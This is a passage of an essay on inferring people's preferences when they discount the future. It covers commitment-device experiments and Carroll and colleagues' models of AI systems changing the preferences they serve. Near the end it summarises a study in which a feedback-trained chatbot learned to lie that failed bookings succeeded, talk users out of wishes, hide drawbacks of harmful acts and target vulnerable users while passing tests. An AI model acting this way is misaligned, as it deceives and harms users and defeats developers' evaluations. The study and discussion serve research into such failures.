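| Explanation | Dinner | Weekend | Weekend minus dinner, as she sees it | Choice with equal weight on all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys his company | 2 | 12 | 12/4 − 2 = 1 | weekend |
| She dreads his company | −2 | −4 | −4/4 + 2 = 1 | dinner |

In the first case, she looks forward to the weekend. In the second, she is putting off something unpleasant and would do better to get it over with tonight. An AI correcting for her discounting should book the weekend in the first case and the dinner in the second. Both explanations give every observation the same probability, so if the AI thought the first was nine times as likely before it observed her, it would still think so after a thousand observations.

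The example follows a construction in Skalse and Abate's proof, which adds any amount x to the immediate reward and x/d(t) to a reward at delay t, where d(t) is the discount weight for that delay. Here x is −4 and the weekend's discount weight is 1/4, so the weekend's reward changes by −16. Both options become worse by 4 for her, but they change by different amounts for someone who discounts differently.

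Skalse and Abate prove two general versions, both for environments in which every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. The first applies when the person and the planner whose choices the AI is trying to compute have discount functions that differ at some delay that can occur. In that case, there is an environment in which, for every reward function, another one produces the same behaviour in the person but different behaviour in the planner. This version does not rule out that such environments are rare.

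The second version closes most of that gap. It applies to nearly every environment, since it only requires that the person's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one situation where the episode continues. The two discount functions must also differ at a delay of one step. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives the next step a weight of 1/2, so the result covers every consistent planner except one who halves the value of everything at each step. Both versions hold for naive, sophisticated and resolute people.

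These results don't prevent an AI from predicting or imitating the person in the environment where it observed her. They matter for an AI that tries to remove her bias and serve the preferences that remain, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman hoped to do with the walker who ate donuts. Their program could give an answer partly because it started with a limited range of possible utilities.

The theorems also prove only that a rival reward function exists, not that it is plausible, and they cover one environment at a time. In the example, the observer could ask the woman a week earlier, when the dinner is one week away and the weekend is four weeks away. If she enjoys her cousin's company, the weekend then seems better by 12/5 − 2/2 = 1.4, and she chooses it 80% of the time. If she dreads it, the difference is −4/5 + 2/2 = 0.2, and she chooses the weekend 55% of the time. With enough answers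 of this kind, the observer could tell which explanation is right.

But there are also rival explanations in the larger environment, which includes both choices. In one of them, agreeing to the weekend a week early is pleasant in itself, and the days of waiting afterwards are unpleasant by twice as much. With her discounting, these two effects cancel out. An observer can reasonably reject this explanation as far-fetched, but in doing so he relies on what he already believes about people.

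### Assumptions, words and other evidence

People make such judgements all the time and often agree about when a friend has made a mistake, although in theory they face the same problem as a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observing behaviour, which they call normative because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are plausible. They hope that a few of these assumptions, together with enough data, will let a machine infer the rest.

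One such assumption, that people don't systematically aim for the opposite of what they want, rules out the anti-rational guest, and hardly anyone would object to it. An assumption about how much weight a person should give to a burger within reach is much more controversial. The theorem shows that designers need some assumptions of this kind, but it doesn't show that they are all arbitrary or equally doubtful. A bad assumption can do harm, since an AI that is confident but wrong about a person's reward function may act on the error without asking her.

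The observer could also ask the person what she wants. The theorem still applies, because what she says is also behaviour. The anti-rational guest might throw away the nuts and say she is delighted to be rid of them. So the observer has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This is a weaker assumption than an exact theory of temptation, and people already make it whenever they talk to each other. Asking would also help with the cousin, since the woman could say whether she likes him.

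People are less reliable when explaining their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who completed all five sessions to score how much each fact had influenced them. People with stable answers gave scores that matched their fitted models less well than other people's scores did, probably because they listed facts they had hardly used. When participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in their own words, the groups didn't differ clearly. So a person's explanation can suggest why she changed her mind, but a researcher should check it against what she does next.

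Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also distinguish between explanations that fit the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who must decide whether to call. Her opponent, Bob, could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he has the winning hand.

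If she were a computer program, we could look for her preference in the code. A program that estimates its chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above 50% is playing for money, while one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50% is playing for Bob to win. This method works only if the parts of the program represent what their names suggest, and a human brain has no such names to start from.

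A more recent possibility is to use large language models, which have already learned a good deal about how people judge mistakes. The human writing they are trained on is full of regret, advice, excuses and gossip about other people's bad decisions. Such a model can describe a guest who throws away her nuts as someone resisting temptation, without first testing the possibility that she is anti-rational. This is consistent with the theorem, whose result depends on the programming language. The sensible explanation may need very few additional bits in a system that already contains human ideas about mistakes.

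The model gets this advantage from text that people wrote, so it also picks up their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A language model may be very good at giving a typical judgement of a late-night burger and still be wrong about Alice, who might not share that judgement.

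Experiments can show how much an AI achieves with modest assumptions, though they cannot overturn the theorems. Researchers could fit a model to half of a person's choices, have it predict which of the others she will later call mistakes, and repeat this with several sets of assumptions that she finds acceptable. If the predictions are accurate and the different sets lead to the same advice, the remaining ambiguity matters little in practice. If the advice changes with the assumptions, she should have a say in choosing them, because what she gets depends on them. The test relies on her later, calmer verdict, though, and she might have defended the same choices when she made them.

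## Whether the planning self should overrule the tempted self

If a person's calmer judgment decides which of her choices were mistakes, her planning self has an advantage over her tempted self. Most of the designs described so far favor the planning self in this way. Evans and colleagues count the pull of a nearby donut as a bias, and Armstrong gives a craving less weight if the person wishes to be rid of it. Field experiments can test part of the assumption that the planning self should be favored. They show how many people want someone to hold them to their plans, what happens when someone does, and whether they approve afterwards.

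### People who bind themselves

In the second stage of Read and van Leeuwen's snack study, workers could choose again when their snacks arrived, a week after they had ordered them. Among those who chose after lunch both times, 26% had ordered an unhealthy snack, but about 70% took one in the second stage. The reversal is large even in people who have just eaten, but it doesn't show which choice was the mistake.

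People who accept a restriction in advance provide better evidence for the planning self. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 current and former clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only added feature. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average bank savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by about 80% relative to a control group.

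Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a harsher scheme in the same country. They offered 781 smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months. Those who then failed a urine test lost the money to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer affected only those who signed up, it made about 3 in 11 of them quit.

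Frank Schilbach gave 229 low-income workers in Chennai a high-return savings account. Over three weeks, he paid a randomly chosen group of them to be sober when they visited his office. The payments reduced daytime drinking, measured by breathalyser, and raised savings by about 60%. Higher earnings and lower spending on alcohol explained no more than half of the rise. More than half of the workers were willing to give up money to receive payments that depended on being sober.

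Demand for restraint was highest in a study of phone use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each phone app. Changes took effect only the next day, so someone who had reached a limit usually couldn't lift it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a later brief on the experiment, reports that 89% used the limit-setting tool at least once. Over 12 weeks, the limits cut use of the six most tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

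Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use of these apps. This is more than the limits removed, because the apps are habit-forming. In another part of the experiment, they paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less one day weakens the urge to use them the next, so in their model, permanently removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day.

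The estimate comes from volunteers early in the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits to match the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have done less without this guidance. The 31% also depends on their definition of a self-control problem as use beyond what a person would have chosen in advance. The experiment therefore measures how much the two selves differ in the screen time they choose, and calling that difference a "problem" already favors the planning self.

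### What signing a contract reveals

Voluntary commitment contracts usually attract 10% to 30% of the people offered them. One could assume that these people know their weaknesses. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. They let members choose between receiving a sum of money unconditionally and receiving the same sum only if they went to the gym often enough. The condition could only cost members money, so choosing it made sense only as a way to push themselves to go. Many chose it, and they exercised more.

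Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid only if a member went to the gym *less* often. About half of the people who signed up to go more also signed up to go less. Few people have a plan that both contracts would help them keep. Some members probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and others may have wanted to please the researchers. Signing was only weakly related to separate measures of how time-inconsistent a member was. When the researchers made some members more aware of their time inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off on average.

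Allcott and colleagues reply that this criticism applies less to their phone users. The gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, but the phone users set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. Those who used the limits more also scored higher on other measures of perceived self-control problems. The reply is convincing, and it suggests that a restriction is much better evidence of what someone wants when she keeps it than when she only agrees to it.

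The people who ask for restrictions may be the ones who need them least. Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger ran two grocery delivery programmes in which customers chose food in advance and could change their order when it arrived. About half accepted an offer to commit to their advance order, but they tended to be more consistent in their choices than those who refused. An AI that waits for people to restrict their own choices may therefore help those who expect to be tempted but miss those who don't.

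### When a deadline costs more than delay

Outside experiments, people rarely buy commitment devices, which restrict their own later choices. Laibson (2015), in *Why don’t present-biased agents make commitments?*, finds that markets have produced hardly any without the involvement of behavioural economists or their students. Even in experiments, people seldom pay much for them. This is partly because people underestimate how tempted they will be, but Laibson shows that someone who predicts her own behaviour perfectly can also have good reason to refuse them.

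He considers a one-hour chore, such as joining a pension plan. Suppose giving up an hour costs a person anything from $0 to $40, depending on the day, with every value equally likely. She learns the cost each morning. Each day she delays costs her another $5. She is present-biased, so she weights everything after today by 0.7.

With a deadline of tomorrow, the chore costs her $20 on average. Without one, she waits for a day when her hour is cheap enough. Let V be the total cost she can expect if she is free to wait. She does the chore when her hour costs less than

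c* = 0.7 × (5 + V)

since that is how she weighs the $5 loss and the remaining cost of putting it off. Solving the model gives a cutoff of about $14.70 and an expected cost V of about $16. Without present bias, her cutoff would be $20 and V would be $15. Procrastination therefore costs her only about $1, and the deadline would cost her $4 more than procrastinating, because it might force her to do the chore on a bad day.

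If each day of delay cost $15, she would gain only about $1.30 from a deadline. With this much variation in the cost of her hour, the gain never exceeds about $2, however much delay costs, so a contract that costs $5 in fees and trouble is never worth it to her. Someone who underestimates her own bias expects to gain even less.

Laibson adds that free or nearly free commitments may attract people. An AI assistant makes them nearly free, because Alice can ask for a refusal in one sentence, though she would still lose flexibility. Because asking is so easy, her request is weaker evidence of what she wants than the money that Schilbach's workers gave up.

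An assistant might reduce that loss. A contract in Laibson's model can't make exceptions for bad days, because only the person knows what her time is worth on a given day, and when tempted she could always claim to be having a bad one. An assistant that can see her calendar can check part of this claim. It could hold her to the deadline on an empty afternoon and release her when her child is ill.

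### Commitments that fail

A restriction can also be too weak. Anett John tested a savings account in the Philippines in which people promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. About a quarter of those offered the account opened one. Offering it raised average savings about four times as much as offering an account that only restricted withdrawals. Yet 55% of the people who opened the account defaulted and paid the penalty. John's *When Commitment Fails* argues that offering commitment benefits people who fully understand their self-control problems but may harm those who understand them only partly.

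The guest with the nuts shows how this can happen. At the table, eating was worth 6 − 8/2 = 2 to her. Suppose she believes beforehand that she will count the later cost of 8 at 60% instead of half. She then expects eating to be worth only

6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2

and agrees to an immediate fine of 1.5, thinking it is more than enough. When the nuts arrive, the pull is 2, so she eats them and pays the fine. She would have been better off with a fine above 2 or with none.

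Roughly two in three of Giné's smokers who signed failed the test and lost their deposits. In Malawi, Laura Derksen and colleagues (2025) offered HIV tests to men at high risk. Some could make an ordinary appointment, and others could put up money they would lose if they didn't come. The appointments more than doubled testing rates, while most men who put up money lost it. The appointments worked best for men who wanted commitment, so these men benefited from some structure but did not need a penalty.

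Benefits can also be small or temporary. In a 2019 review, Sheridan and colleagues combined three trials with 409 participants and found that commitments increased short-term weight loss by an average of 1.5 kg, with a wide margin of error. If a strict assistant refuses a dieter a burger and she eventually buys one elsewhere, she has been frustrated by the refusals and has still broken her diet.

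### Regret at too much restraint

Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan (2006) asked people to recall a choice between work and pleasure, either from the past week or from about five years earlier. When the choice was long ago, people who had chosen pleasure regretted it less and people who had chosen work regretted it more. Kivetz and Keinan explain that guilt about an indulgence fades, while the feeling of having missed out grows.

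Someone who spends her evenings studying may therefore be glad of it next week but regret it in five years. This doesn't prove that she studied too much. People remember a party they missed more easily than an exam they would otherwise have failed, and hard work may give people the leisure to regret it later. But the finding undermines the assumption that a longer view always favours restraint. It probably matters more for holidays and evenings with friends than for cigarettes, since few people wish five years later that they had smoked more.

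### Impatience as caution

Someone who takes a smaller reward today may simply doubt that the larger one will ever arrive. Suppose a promised reward has a constant risk λ of disappearing each week. The chance that it survives t weeks is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting. If she doesn't know λ, she has to average over the possible values. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that this can produce a hyperbola. If her beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is

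∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), with λ running from 0 to infinity

This is the hyperbolic formula from earlier, although this person has no craving and makes no mistake. If a reward has already lasted for some time, the risk of losing it is probably low, so each further week of delay reduces its value by less.

In the earlier choice between $50 and $100 two weeks later, with k = 1 per week, a cautious person and a tempted person make the same plans. They differ only once a ten-week wait for the $50 is over. By then the promise has held for ten weeks, so the cautious person thinks it safer than she did before. The $100 is now worth 100 × 11/13, or about $85, to her, and she waits as planned. It is worth only about $33 to the tempted person, who takes the $50 instead.

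| When the person chooses | Cautious person | Tempted person |
|---|---|---|
| $50 today or $100 in two weeks | takes $50 | takes $50 |
| the same choice, ten weeks in advance | plans to wait | plans to wait |
| after those ten weeks have passed | waits | takes $50 |

An AI that asks all its questions on one day can't tell these people apart. It has to track a plan until the date arrives.

The two people also need different kinds of help. Someone who knows she will be tempted should be willing to pay to decide early, while someone who expects to learn something should be willing to pay to decide late. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, used this difference to study why people who say they value privacy give away their data. He offered 357 people a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they kept this private.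 They could choose immediately, or wait a week and choose with more information about the website. They received the voucher on the same date either way.

When both times offered the same vouchers, 22% waited to choose. When waiting reduced the vouchers by $1, 14% waited. In a third group, where choosing early cost $1, 61% waited and 10% chose the private voucher early. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and so were responding mainly to uncertainty.

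The experiment is weaker evidence than this suggests. The big shift towards waiting came when waiting paid $1 more, so people may simply have waited for the extra money. The direct comparison is between only 17 people (14%) and 12 (10%). Another 29% of the third group gave up $1 to choose the public voucher early, and they presumably weren't guarding against temptation. They may have wanted to finish the survey. If so, some of the 12 who chose the private voucher early may have too. Sozou's result is a better reason than this experiment to take the uncertainty explanation seriously. Cofone also says his findings are compatible with people being tempted to use an app in the first place.

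### Can anything break the tie?

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) refuse to favour either self on the basis of choices alone. Under their criterion, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If she chooses x in advance but y on the spot, the criterion doesn't rank them.

The nuts example shows how much this criterion leaves undecided. Suppose the later harm from eating them is c instead of 8. When she decides an hour ahead, eating is worth 6/2 − c/2, so she rejects it if c is above 6. At the table, eating is worth 6 − c/2, so she rejects it only if c is above 12. The criterion therefore ranks eating higher when c is below 6 and abstaining higher when c is above 12. Between 6 and 12, a range that includes the original value of 8, her two selves disagree and the AI has no ranking to follow.

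Discarding impaired choices can narrow the range, but Bernheim and Rangel require evidence of impairment other than the choices themselves. A breathalyser provides such evidence about Schilbach's drinkers, since alcohol impairs judgement in ways researchers can measure separately. The guest's ordinary appetite for nuts is not evidence of impairment, because she wants them while knowing what they are and what they do to her dinner.

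Defenders of the planning self can point out that people often take steps at noon to control what they do at midnight, but at midnight they seldom try to stop themselves from dieting the next day. This is partly because the planning self acts first, and the tempted self can usually get what she wants without restricting the planning self.

But present bias implies a deeper asymmetry, because the tempted self shares the planning self's view of every evening except this one. At the table, the guest wants tonight's nuts, but she would rather someone removed tomorrow's. Those are still in the future, so eating them is worth −1 to her, just as eating tonight's was when she planned this evening. She disagrees about tonight's nuts with what she thought yesterday and, if her regret is real, with what she will think tomorrow.

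This majority is some evidence that the wish to abstain is more deeply rooted, but it can't settle the matter, because the selves who outvote the tempted self won't taste the nuts. Deciding by majority would also rule out many pleasures that have later drawbacks, including some that Kivetz and Keinan's participants wished they had chosen. The planning self can also be the one who needs help. Someone with anorexia may plan her meals carefully, throw food away, and see her hunger as the temptation. Her plans are stable and far-sighted, but an assistant that enforced them could endanger her life.

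Later approval is a better guide, since people can look back and disapprove of either self's choice. In the phone experiment, people with limits reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal, and that they were less likely to lose sleep to their phones or use them mindlessly. They would give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits. People whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut their use also scored higher on an index of well-being. They concentrated better and were less distracted, but showed no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

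Even this approval has weaknesses. "Ideal" screen time is another judgement by the planning self, and the habit results suggest that a period of restraint changes what people want afterwards. Approval the next morning may also turn into regret five years later. Approval is most convincing when someone has lived both with and without the restriction and still prefers it on several widely spaced occasions.

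The evidence supports helping the planning self in some areas, especially where people keep choosing restrictions and are glad of the results, but it doesn't support a general rule that the planning self should always overrule the tempted self. The case for helping the planning self is good for phones and daytime drinking. For what someone eats on a single evening, an assistant needs to know more about the person.

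### From one discarded bowl to a standing order

Suppose an assistant that does the household shopping sees its owner tip a bowl of nuts into the bin. It should ask why she threw them away and what she would like it to do about nuts in future, rather than take them off the shopping list permanently on the theory that her planning self was removing a temptation. She might have been clearing up after guests, or the nuts might have been stale.

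Her answer may be a passing idea, as some of the gym contracts seem to have been. The assistant could use Carrera's check and ask her on another day whether she would like it to always keep nuts in the house. If she says yes to both, her answers don't amount to an instruction. The assistant could also make the restriction last two weeks and then ask whether she wants to renew it, because renewing a restriction she has lived with is better evidence of what she wants than agreeing to a new one.

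The order also needs limits. Discarding one bowl on one evening doesn't show that she wants to avoid nuts at Christmas, or to avoid crisps. The more her circumstances vary, the less a fixed rule will suit her, so the assistant should ask about exceptions while she is calm. If she keeps adding foods to the list, skips meals or loses weight quickly, it should stop enforcing her restrictions and encourage her to see a doctor.

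If she later asks for nuts, the assistant should find out whether anything has changed. For example, friends may be coming, or she may have stopped worrying about her weight. It can also ask whether she would like nuts next week, as Alice's assistant did to tell a craving from a change of mind.

A delay seems a better response than a flat refusal or a fine. The phone users' limits worked even though users could change them for the next day and nobody lost a deposit. The assistant could agree to add nuts to tomorrow's delivery unless she cancels in the morning. This protects her from a craving that lasts an hour, and makes her wait only one day if she has really changed her mind. If she keeps buying nuts at the corner shop instead, the restriction is failing, and the assistant should suggest dropping it before suggesting a stricter one.

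The AI should ask for her verdict more than once. The morning after a refusal, it can ask whether she is relieved, and a few months later, whether she has missed anything. It should also ask about the evenings when she ate the nuts, since she may be glad of some of them.

People who never throw anything away may have no conflict, or they may be naive and expect to resist next time. The assistant can show such a person how often her evenings have departed from her plans, and offer a limit without imposing one. She might also accept restrictions she never sought. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes how people, including naive ones, may join an organisation because its members have done well, and accept its restrictions along with membership. Someone could likewise choose a strict assistant because her friends are happy with theirs.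 Her choice would show that she trusts their experience, but the assistant would still have to find out whether she has a plan of her own for it to protect.

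## Whether an AI may change the preferences it serves

An assistant meant to satisfy Alice can change her preferences instead of choosing between her plan and her craving. Carroll and colleagues continue her story with an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she settles into a routine of unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

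An AI can satisfy a person's preference or change it into one that is easier to satisfy. A system that only maximises satisfaction has no reason to prefer the first. But people pay teachers and therapists to change what they want, so a ban on all influence would rule out some of the most useful things an assistant could do. The dispute is about which changes an AI may bring about, and which of the person's preferences should be used to judge them, such as those held before the change or after it.

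### A reward function that can move

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability of each next situation, and one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can then change both the world and the person:

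(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T(· | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and T gives the probabilities of what comes next. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be worth 100 to someone in one frame of mind and −100 in another.

The model uses a deliberately loose definition of preference change. A person's θ may change when they have just eaten breakfast and don't want another, or when they learn a fact. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to treat hunger and beliefs separately from preferences, but they point out that current reward-learning methods can't reliably tell them apart.

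A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy that was best according to all of them would be the obvious one for the AI to follow, but without one, someone has to decide which of the person's possible selves should judge. A designer could treat θ as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it, but would still have to decide which θ should judge which action.

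### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then leaves him alone, he returns to his old self. His two selves value the AI's actions as follows.

| | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

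Bob currently wants the AI never to show him conspiracy material, even if he came to believe it, but the conspiracy theorist he could become would want the AI always to show it, even if he stopped believing it. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's feelings at that step, a rule that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because the old Bob judges it. Every later one earns 100, because the converted Bob does. Over n steps, the totals are

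converting him: −100 + 100(n − 1)

leaving him alone: 10n

Leaving him alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him is better over three, by 100 to 30, and over ten, by 800 to 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore accept the one loss and convert him. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time follow roughly this rule, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

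A defender of real-time reward could say that the AI is right because Bob ends up with a total reward of 800. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the scores makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same to both Bobs, which is the problem Pettigrew faced when he put different selves on one scale. The old Bob can't protect himself by reporting a stronger aversion. If he assigns the first step a reward of −10,000, the converted Bob can assign 10,000 to each later step, and both can keep raising their numbers with no natural limit.

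Real-time reward can even favour an influence that all of a person's selves reject. In another example, a person's present self scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Her influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer being left alone by 5 points, but over ten steps the AI can score 185 by influencing her until the last step, compared with 50 by always leaving her alone.

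### Judging from the end or from the beginning

Final reward scores everything that happened by the person's judgement at the end. The motive is reasonable, because people often understand their choices better in hindsight. But the AI can influence that final judgement, and what Bob loses by his original standard no longer counts against it. Even with a single step, the AI scores 100 for converting Bob, judged by his new standard, and 10 for leaving him alone, judged by his old one.

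Initial reward scores everything by the person's judgement at the start. This seems safer, because the AI gains nothing directly from making the person easier to please. If the AI meets Bob before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, it leaves him alone. If it meets him afterwards, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every year might not help, because he will give the same answer as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist. A therapy chatbot with this objective could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that a client endorsed at his first session, even if he would have questioned them later.

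Serving someone's first wish can also make them miserable later. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and value each further step of that life at −10.

Suppose young Derek values each year as a poet at 10 and each year of any other life at 0. Over ten years, an AI that serves this original preference scores 100 by pushing him into poetry. If he enjoys the first year at 10 and dislikes the other nine at −10 each, his feelings add up to −80. Derek might still have good reason to become a poet, since he knew that it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that keeps pushing him after he has stopped wanting that life is harder to defend.

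An AI can even change what someone wants in order to fulfil their original wish. In one admittedly rather implausible example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but his score is −5 by his new standard, because he is anxious and still drinks less than he aims for.

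### Eight rules, and one pair of cases

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that an AI could follow when preferences change.

| Objective | Rule | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Score each step by the person's judgement at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Score every step by her judgement at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The AI can shape the final judgement |
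| Initial reward | Score every step by her judgement at the start | The AI should gain nothing by changing her | It can lock in her first preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the judgement she would have had without the AI | She can develop in her own way | It ignores improvements the AI could help her make, and can still push Derek into poetry |
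| Constrained real-time reward | Use real-time reward, but let her preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI | This rules out influence | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Score only the present step, by her present judgement | The AI should not plan to profit from later changes | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Score every step by one chosen reward function | One of her possible judgements may be the right one | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change her |
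| ParetoUD | Do only what every possible self likes at least as much as inaction, and choose an option that can't be improved for one self without hurting another | No self should lose because the AI exists | Often only inaction passes |

Several views from earlier sections are forms of privileged reward. Yudkowsky would have the AI use a person's extrapolated judgement, and Evans and colleagues would have it use her preferences with the biases removed.

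Carroll and colleagues argue that a rule based only on the structure of the model may never be enough to avoid all these failures. In their second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100.

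These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions move Diana between her two states just as they move Bob. Someone might still think that the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, though Diana might also have every right to stay on the couch. Any rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so on that view it will get one of them wrong. To tell the cases apart, the AI needs information that the model leaves out, such as whether the theories are false and whether Diana asked for a trainer.

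### How far ahead the AI should plan

An AI that planned only two steps ahead would have left Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues prove that a longer horizon can change this. Their theorem covers settings with a finite number of situations and two reward functions, where chance plays no part and the person can't change back after the AI has influenced her. If the AI can achieve a higher average real-time reward per step after influencing her than it ever could without doing so, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence her.

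The theorem holds because the AI loses only once by influencing someone but gains at every later step. If it loses 1,000 by changing someone and then gains an extra 1 per step, it breaks even after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies.

A short horizon is no cure, because some influence pays off immediately. Clickbait attracts a reader at first but leaves her disillusioned with the service, so she values its later recommendations less. Suppose a good article is worth 5 to a trusting reader and clickbait is worth 8, but anything the service shows her after clickbait is worth only 2. An AI that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over five steps, this gives

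8 + 4 × 2 = 16

while five good articles give 25. An AI with a five-step horizon would see that clickbait is a bad way to start. (Its best plan is to serve four good articles and then one piece of clickbait, when it no longer has to care about her trust.)

YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may let a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. Designers therefore can't choose a horizon that prevents every kind of harmful influence.

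Designers may not know which planning horizon they have chosen. Suppose a video site picks each video based on how long it predicts the whole session will last, then retrains its predictions on the results. Although the site appears to plan only one step at a time, Carroll and colleagues argue that repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-term planning if the predictions are accurate enough.

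### Only what every self accepts

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight rules that still allow influence. It rejects any policy that even one possible self considers worse than inaction. Among the remaining policies, it looks for one that the AI can't improve for any self without making another worse off.

The rule works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The AI can encourage either career or do nothing. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the rule allows the AI to encourage either one.

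For Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is inaction. This seems right for Bob, but the same rule would also stop a personal trainer from doing much of what people hire trainers for. The rule gives a veto to every self the AI could bring about, however unlikely that self is. Bob might welcome a lesson in checking sources, but the AI may not offer it if the conspiracy theorist he could become would hate it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

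### Early experiments with simulated users

These examples show that an AI can have an incentive to change people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would lead a model to act on such an incentive. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

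In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second tactic closely fits the worry about changing preferences, because the chatbot couldn't satisfy the user's wish and tried to weaken it instead.

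In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This raised its ratings because the users enjoyed the harmful action. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

They also varied the share of users who would reward a chatbot for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to identify those users from their background information and encouraged their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who tested it on typical users could easily have missed this. Adding safety data to the training only slightly reduced the harmful behaviour, but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests.

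The experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can produce manipulation without anyone intending it. But the model was weak by current standards, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Simulated users also have no lives outside the conversation, so the study can't show how far a chatbot changes what real people want.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

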